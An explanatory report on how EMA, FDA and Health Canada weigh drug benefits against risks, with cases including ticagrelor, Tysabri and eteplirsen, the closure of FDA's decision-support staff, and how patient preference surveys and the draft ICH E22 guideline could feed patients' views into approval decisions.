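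EMA adopted effects tables after a 2009–2011 project on benefit-risk methods. As Chisholm and colleagues explain, it also chose an eight-step guide called PrOACT-URL, which takes assessors from defining the problem to checking that a decision is consistent with earlier ones. The guide is descriptive and requires no weights. EMA can add multicriteria decision analysis in complicated cases, and sometimes the company supplies it. The maker of Gardasil, a human papillomavirus vaccine, did so when it sought to add the prevention of anal cancer to the vaccine's uses. Its analysis gave vaccination 66 points and no vaccination 46, and changing the assumptions made little difference.

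In its ticagrelor report, however, EMA weighed the effects in words. It judged that the extra bleeding roughly cancelled the small cardiovascular benefit. It also cited a combined count of irreversible harms: death from any cause, heart attack, stroke, fatal bleeding and bleeding inside the skull. At least one of these occurred in 10.1 percent of patients on ticagrelor and 10.8 percent on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The count leaves out all other major bleeds, which in effect gives them a weight of zero. Even a reviewer who ignored those bleeds would therefore have had only weak evidence of a net benefit.

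AstraZeneca had asked EMA to approve ticagrelor only for patients who had undergone percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery. These patients appeared to do better in the trial. EMA thought this might be a chance result of examining many subgroups, and AstraZeneca withdrew the request in March 2021. Health Canada accepted much the same restriction. In its *Regulatory Decision Summary for Brilinta*, it judged the benefit-risk balance unfavourable for the trial population as a whole but favourable for patients who have had the procedure and are at high risk of clots.

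The three regulators disagreed about at least two things: how bad a major bleed is, and whether to trust a result in a subgroup. EMA stated no weights, so a reader cannot tell how much each of these contributed to its disagreement with FDA. Published weights from both agencies would have shown this, and that is a stronger argument for numerical weights than FDA's greater confidence in its own decision.

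### Numbers without a total score

Under its 2023 guidance, FDA will let extra analyses, such as a weighted total, inform a decision but never determine it. Companies can also estimate outcomes that a trial did not measure, such as long-term benefit, or model what would happen in ordinary use. FDA advises them to specify the analysis in advance and to supply enough detail for FDA to verify the results. Specifying it in advance makes it harder for companies to pick a method that confirms what they already believe.

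FDA used an estimate without weights in 2023, when it approved the first over-the-counter oral contraceptive. Flaws in the main study made it hard to tell how reliably women would take the pill. The decision-support staff therefore used the participants' previous contraceptive methods, if any, to estimate how often similar women would become pregnant if the pill stayed prescription-only.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the women had used no contraception and had an 80 percent chance of pregnancy in a year, and the other half had used a method with a 10 percent chance. The average is 45 percent, so the new pill would prevent pregnancies if fewer than 45 percent of these women became pregnant in a year of using it, even if many missed doses. Eggers and colleagues report that the real analysis reassured the signatory authority that wider access would mean fewer unintended pregnancies.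 The staff could not fix the study's flaws, but they showed that FDA could decide without knowing exactly how well women would follow the instructions.

Regulators have more reason to build models for vaccines, because a vaccine's benefit depends on how much infection is circulating as well as on the product. In *Quantitative benefit-risk analysis for prophylactic vaccines*, Yang, Yogurtcu and colleagues (2026) say that reviewers should add a numerical analysis when the balance of benefits and risks is close, provided that they have adequate data and a sound method. Without these, reviewers have to rely on judgement. They can decide without a numerical analysis when benefits clearly outweigh risks, or the reverse.

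FDA faced a close question in 2021, when it reviewed the licence application for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors had reported inflammation of the heart or its lining after vaccination, mostly in adolescent boys and young men. FDA's analysts therefore modelled the six months after vaccination for males aged 16 to 29. They estimated how many COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions, intensive care stays and deaths the vaccine would prevent, and compared these with the cases, admissions and deaths from heart inflammation it would cause.

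Analysts can sometimes avoid most of the argument about weights by measuring benefits and harms in the same unit. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of two rotavirus vaccines, which prevent severe diarrhoea in infants but slightly raise the risk of a bowel obstruction. The researchers compared the hospital admissions the vaccines prevented with those they caused. This method works less well when an admission for one condition is much more dangerous than an admission for the other.

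A study of whooping cough vaccines used a score weighted by clinical and epidemiological experts to compare an older vaccine made from whole bacteria with a newer one made from parts of them. The researchers ran many simulations with different plausible inputs and gave each vaccine a score from 0 to 100 in every run. The older vaccine generally scored better, but the ranges of scores overlapped considerably. Reporting the ranges partly addresses FDA's concern that readers will mistake a single total for a firm finding.

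### The closure of the decision-support staff

By 2020, the Decision Support and Analysis Staff had grown out of the drug centre's Benefit-Risk Team. Its numerical work had begun to prove useful in some reviews, particularly of heart and kidney drugs. A reorganisation closed the staff by April 2025 and also ended the centre's research on communicating risk.

In July 2026, Eggers and colleagues named no successor and hoped FDA would bring such a group back. They thought it could do so readily because the tools, training and worked examples survive. The biologics centre has its own analysts, including several of the FDA scientists who wrote the 2026 vaccine paper with Yang. Companies can still send the drug centre weighted analyses, and its reviewers still have to check them. But a drug review team that wants to work out its own weights, as the ticagrelor team did, can no longer turn to the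 specialists who guided that analysis.

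## The case for giving patients' views more weight

In FDA's ticagrelor analysis, reviewers decided how bad a major bleed was compared with a heart attack. Advocates of a larger role for patients want people who have the disease to make that judgement, because they live with the symptoms if FDA refuses a useful drug and with the side effects if it approves a harmful one. Medical training helps a reviewer estimate how often a drug will cause a stroke, but it gives the reviewer no special authority on whether a better chance of walking is worth that risk.

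FDA accepts much of this argument. Its 2023 guidance describes patients as experts in the experience of their disease and "the ultimate stakeholders in the outcomes of medical treatment". In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* (2018), Gottlieb compared a 45-year-old father of two with an 80-year-old, both with aggressive prostate cancer, who may want very different things from treatment. He added that patients' views can also depend on the stage of the disease, the alternatives, and whether a drug restores function or only slows the decline. If patients differ this much, both a reviewer who applies one weight to all of them and an advocate who claims to speak for all of them will misjudge some.

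### Tysabri

FDA cites the 2006 return of the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri to the market as an example of patients influencing a decision. Patients had told the advisory committee that they would accept the risk of a rare and often fatal brain disease. By then FDA had new data on effectiveness and a plan to restrict distribution.

According to FDA's 2013 plan, the testimony and the committee's vote indicated that Tysabri met a medical need that other treatments did not. Trials had already measured how well the drug worked. They could not establish whether the extra benefit was worth a small chance of death to the people who would take it, but the patients could speak to that.

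The testimony's effect is harder to judge, because FDA might have allowed the drug back based on the new data and the restrictions alone.

### Meetings about diseases

Before 2013, patients had few ways to address FDA beyond the public comment period at advisory committee meetings, which usually concerned a single product. In the PDUFA V agreement, FDA promised at least 20 meetings on particular diseases. It held 24 by the end of fiscal year 2017. The first, in April 2013, was about chronic fatigue syndrome, which had no approved treatment. Eggers and colleagues report that the meeting directly informed FDA's 2014 guidance on developing drugs for the condition.

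Only patients and caregivers give their views in the main session, and FDA staff may ask follow-up questions. The standard questions include which one to three symptoms affect patients' lives most, what worries them most, which drawbacks of their current treatment are worst, and what they would want from an ideal treatment. FDA has led 30 more meetings since the first. Patient groups have been able to run their own since 2016 and have held more than 100.

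After each of its meetings, FDA publishes a *Voice of the Patient* report that draws on the discussion and written comments. According to FDA's 2018 plan, most of these reports have an appendix with sample entries for the top two rows of the benefit-risk table, *Analysis of Condition* and *Current Treatment Options*. A reviewer who later assesses a drug for the same disease can see from the sample what such entries might contain.

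The meetings therefore help most with the therapeutic context. A reviewer might learn from a report that exhaustion troubles patients more than pain, so a drug that relieves only pain leaves their main complaint untreated. The reviewer will rarely learn how much liver damage patients would risk for relief from exhaustion, because the standard questions do not cover such trade-offs.

### What FDA must disclose

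The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires FDA to publish a brief statement about any patient experience data that a company submitted and FDA reviewed. The requirement covers approved drugs whose applications FDA received from mid-June 2017. The drug centre added a section for the statement to its clinical review template in August 2017. According to the 2023 guidance, reviewers also note when relevant information from outside the application has informed their work.

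Patient experience data can come from anyone, including relatives, patient organisations, researchers and manufacturers. They include patient-reported outcomes and patient preference information, which are easy to confuse. A patient-reported outcome measures how a patient feels or functions, such as a daily pain score in a trial, and can be direct evidence that a drug works. Patient preference information measures how much that pain matters to patients compared with, say, nausea, and helps FDA judge whether the drug's effect is worth the harm.

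FDA must disclose what data it reviewed, but the Act's wording does not require it to explain whether the data changed its decision. This requirement also does not cover drugs FDA refused to approve, which is when patients might most want to know whether FDA had considered their views.

### How a preference survey works

Researchers can measure trade-offs with a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which patients choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments. The researchers pick the attributes to compare, such as the chance of a relapse and the risk of a serious infection, and give each one several levels, such as a relapse risk of 20, 30 or 40 percent. In each question, one treatment is better in some respects and worse in others, so the patient has to give something up. The researchers then use a statistical model to estimate from these choices how much each attribute matters to patients.

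Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug cuts the yearly risk of relapse from 40 to 20 percent but adds a risk of serious infection. The survey yields this estimate of the drug's value to patients, compared with no treatment:

V = 0.06b − 0.30r

Here b is the reduction in relapse risk and r is the added infection risk, both in percentage points. The drug's 20-point reduction in relapse risk is worth 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. An added infection risk of 4 points cancels this benefit, because 0.30 × 4 is also 1.2. On average, patients would therefore accept an added infection risk of up to 4 percentage points for this benefit.

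A common form of the model also predicts how many patients would choose the drug, using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ⱽ):

| Added infection risk | V | Predicted share choosing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.9 | 71% |
| 3 points | 0.3 | 57% |
| 4 points | 0 | 50% |
| 5 points | −0.3 | 43% |

When the risk exceeds the average limit, 43 percent of patients would still take the drug. This simple version cannot distinguish real disagreement among patients from hesitant or careless answers, so researchers may need larger samples and separate estimates for different groups.

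The threshold technique finds the limit more directly. An interviewer keeps the benefit fixed and raises the risk until the patient changes their mind. If a patient accepts an infection risk of 3 percent but refuses 5 percent, the limit lies between the two.

Either method could supply weights for the scoring models that some critics want FDA to use. For ticagrelor, researchers could have asked people with diabetes and narrowed heart arteries how many major bleeds they would accept to prevent one heart attack or stroke.

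In its 2023 guidance, FDA identifies three situations in which preference information may be most useful:

- The treatment has significant risks, or uncertain ones, relative to its expected benefit.
- Patients differ considerably about which benefits and risks matter most.
- Patients are likely to value the benefits differently from healthcare professionals.

Tysabri had the first of these features, and Gottlieb's two men with prostate cancer illustrate the second. If the benefit is large and the risks are trivial, a survey probably wouldn't change the decision.

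### The draft international guideline

Companies may soon have a common standard for these surveys. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements, endorsed a draft in November 2025. The draft, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, advises researchers to involve patients in choosing the attributes, to include the main outcomes of the clinical trials, and to set levels that cover the results expected in those trials. If researchers in the invented survey had asked only about infection risks up to 3 percent, they would have had to guess how patients felt about 5 percent.

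The draft also warns that patients may respond differently to "90 percent avoid infection" and "10 percent get an infection". Researchers can include a question in which one treatment is plainly worse, to see who is not paying attention. Even with these checks, the method has a basic weakness, because people choose between hypothetical treatments and may act differently when the risk is real.

FDA released the draft guideline, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026), for American comment in February 2026 and marked it as not for implementation. Eglovitch (2026), in *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*, reported that a major European drug industry group, like its American counterparts, wanted the guideline to allow for caregivers' views. The draft leaves caregivers out because their preferences differ from patients' and cannot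 replace them. That is a serious omission for diseases of young children, who cannot complete a survey about the risk of death. European groups also questioned how a study from one region could apply in another.

The final guideline is expected in 2027, according to ISPOR's *ICH E22*, an outline for a conference session held by a health economics research society. The outline also notes that there are few concrete examples of regulators acknowledging a role for preference evidence in drug decisions. Better surveys will not increase patients' influence unless regulators use the results and explain how.

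### Whether the right patients are heard

Patients who testify may not be typical. Patients whom a drug has helped have a strong reason to attend a hearing, and any who died from it are necessarily absent. Severe illness, work or lack of money may keep others away. At the Tysabri hearing, the patients who were willing to continue treatment may have been less afraid of the risk than those who had never started.

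FDA's disease meetings have some of the same problems. FDA lets people take part online and send written comments, which makes contributing easier but does not produce a random sample. Eggers and colleagues write that the meeting reports include a caveat that they may not capture the full range of patients' experiences and views.

FDA asks companies that submit preference studies to use a broad and representative sample and to fix the protocol and analysis in advance. Such a sample is hard to recruit. ICH warns that members of advocacy groups, trial participants, people recruited online and patients at specialist clinics may differ from the people who would take the drug. For very rare diseases, some survey methods may not be feasible.

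Sample size also matters. If 57 percent of 50 respondents choose a drug, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the survey cannot show whether a majority wants it. With 500 respondents, the margin falls to about 4 points. But a larger sample does not correct for recruiting an unrepresentative group, so a modest survey of ordinary patients is a better guide to typical preferences than a crowded hearing. A hearing may still raise concerns that the survey's designers missed.

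### Patients who would accept the risk

Even a perfect survey would not settle the decision, because FDA judges a drug for the whole intended population and may refuse one that some patients would knowingly choose. According to the 2023 guidance, this typically happens when a drug has a significant risk and little benefit for most patients, and doctors cannot tell in advance who will do better.

Suppose a drug greatly helps 100 of 1,000 patients and permanently injures 50. It does more good than harm only if one injury counts for less than two successes. If a blood test could identify the 100 who would benefit, and they faced the same 5 percent risk, treating only them would help 100 people and injure about five. The drug would then do more good than harm as long as one injury counted for less than about 20 successes. FDA could approve the drug for that group and describe the test in the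 label.

Without such a test, a patient who is willing to take the risk has the same odds as one who is not. FDA's caution makes sense, since desperation does not make a drug more likely to work. But patients with the same odds can value the outcomes differently. In the invented survey, 43 percent would accept a 5-point infection risk, and all of them would lose that choice if FDA refused the drug based on the average preference.

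Supporters of patient choice can argue that the people who take an approved drug would mostly be those willing to accept its risks, so FDA should not judge the drug as if everyone with the disease would take it. That argument depends on doctors explaining the risks well and patients understanding them. FDA considers whether a label can convey benefits and risks clearly enough for individual decisions, but it has set no threshold for how many willing patients would justify approval. The industry body BIO (2018) asked FDA to explain how it would use patients' input to understand which risks they find acceptable. The 2023 guidance explains when to collect such input but lets reviewers decide how much weight to give it in each case.

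### Eteplirsen and the limits of testimony

Preference information cannot make up for a lack of substantial evidence that a drug works. This rule came under pressure in 2016 over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and gradually lose the ability to walk and later to breathe unaided. Eteplirsen is designed to help those with certain mutations make a shortened form of dystrophin.

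The main trial enrolled only 12 boys, and all of them were taking the drug after the first 24 weeks. The manufacturer, Sarepta, therefore compared their later walking ability with that of untreated boys outside the trial. FDA's reviewers objected that the two groups might have differed from the start, and that the distance a boy walks in six minutes depends partly on effort and encouragement. They also doubted that the drug produced enough dystrophin to help patients. In another study, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal after 48 weeks.

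Dozens of patients, parents and other supporters spoke at an advisory committee meeting that April. Many described boys who had kept abilities that their families had expected them to lose. The committee still voted narrowly against the view that the dystrophin results were likely to predict a benefit. In September, Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, overruled her reviewers and granted accelerated approval based on the increase in dystrophin. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had opposed approval, appealed, but the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, let the decision stand.

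Woodcock formally kept to the rule. She found that the evidence met the legal standard and did not claim that patients' wishes could replace it. But the families' testimony differed in purpose from the testimony about Tysabri. Patients who say they would risk a fatal brain disease for a proven benefit are describing their own values, on which they are the best authority. Parents who say a drug has kept their son walking are making a claim about cause and effect, and they cannot know how he would have done without the drug.

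The families had a stronger argument about uncertainty. If FDA approves a useless drug, patients lose time and money and may suffer side effects, but if it delays a useful one, boys lose muscle they will not regain. Patients can reasonably say which mistake they fear more, and FDA can take that into account when it decides how much uncertainty to accept. Their preference does not show whether such a small increase in dystrophin helps.

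FDA required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm a clinical benefit. European regulators took a stricter view of the evidence and refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (October 2026) profiled Billy Ellsworth, who receives infusions at a Pittsburgh hospital and has done better than expected for his disease. His case is encouraging, but Duchenne progresses at different speeds in different patients, and newspapers are more likely to profile those who have done well. A controlled trial is a much better test of whether eteplirsen helps.
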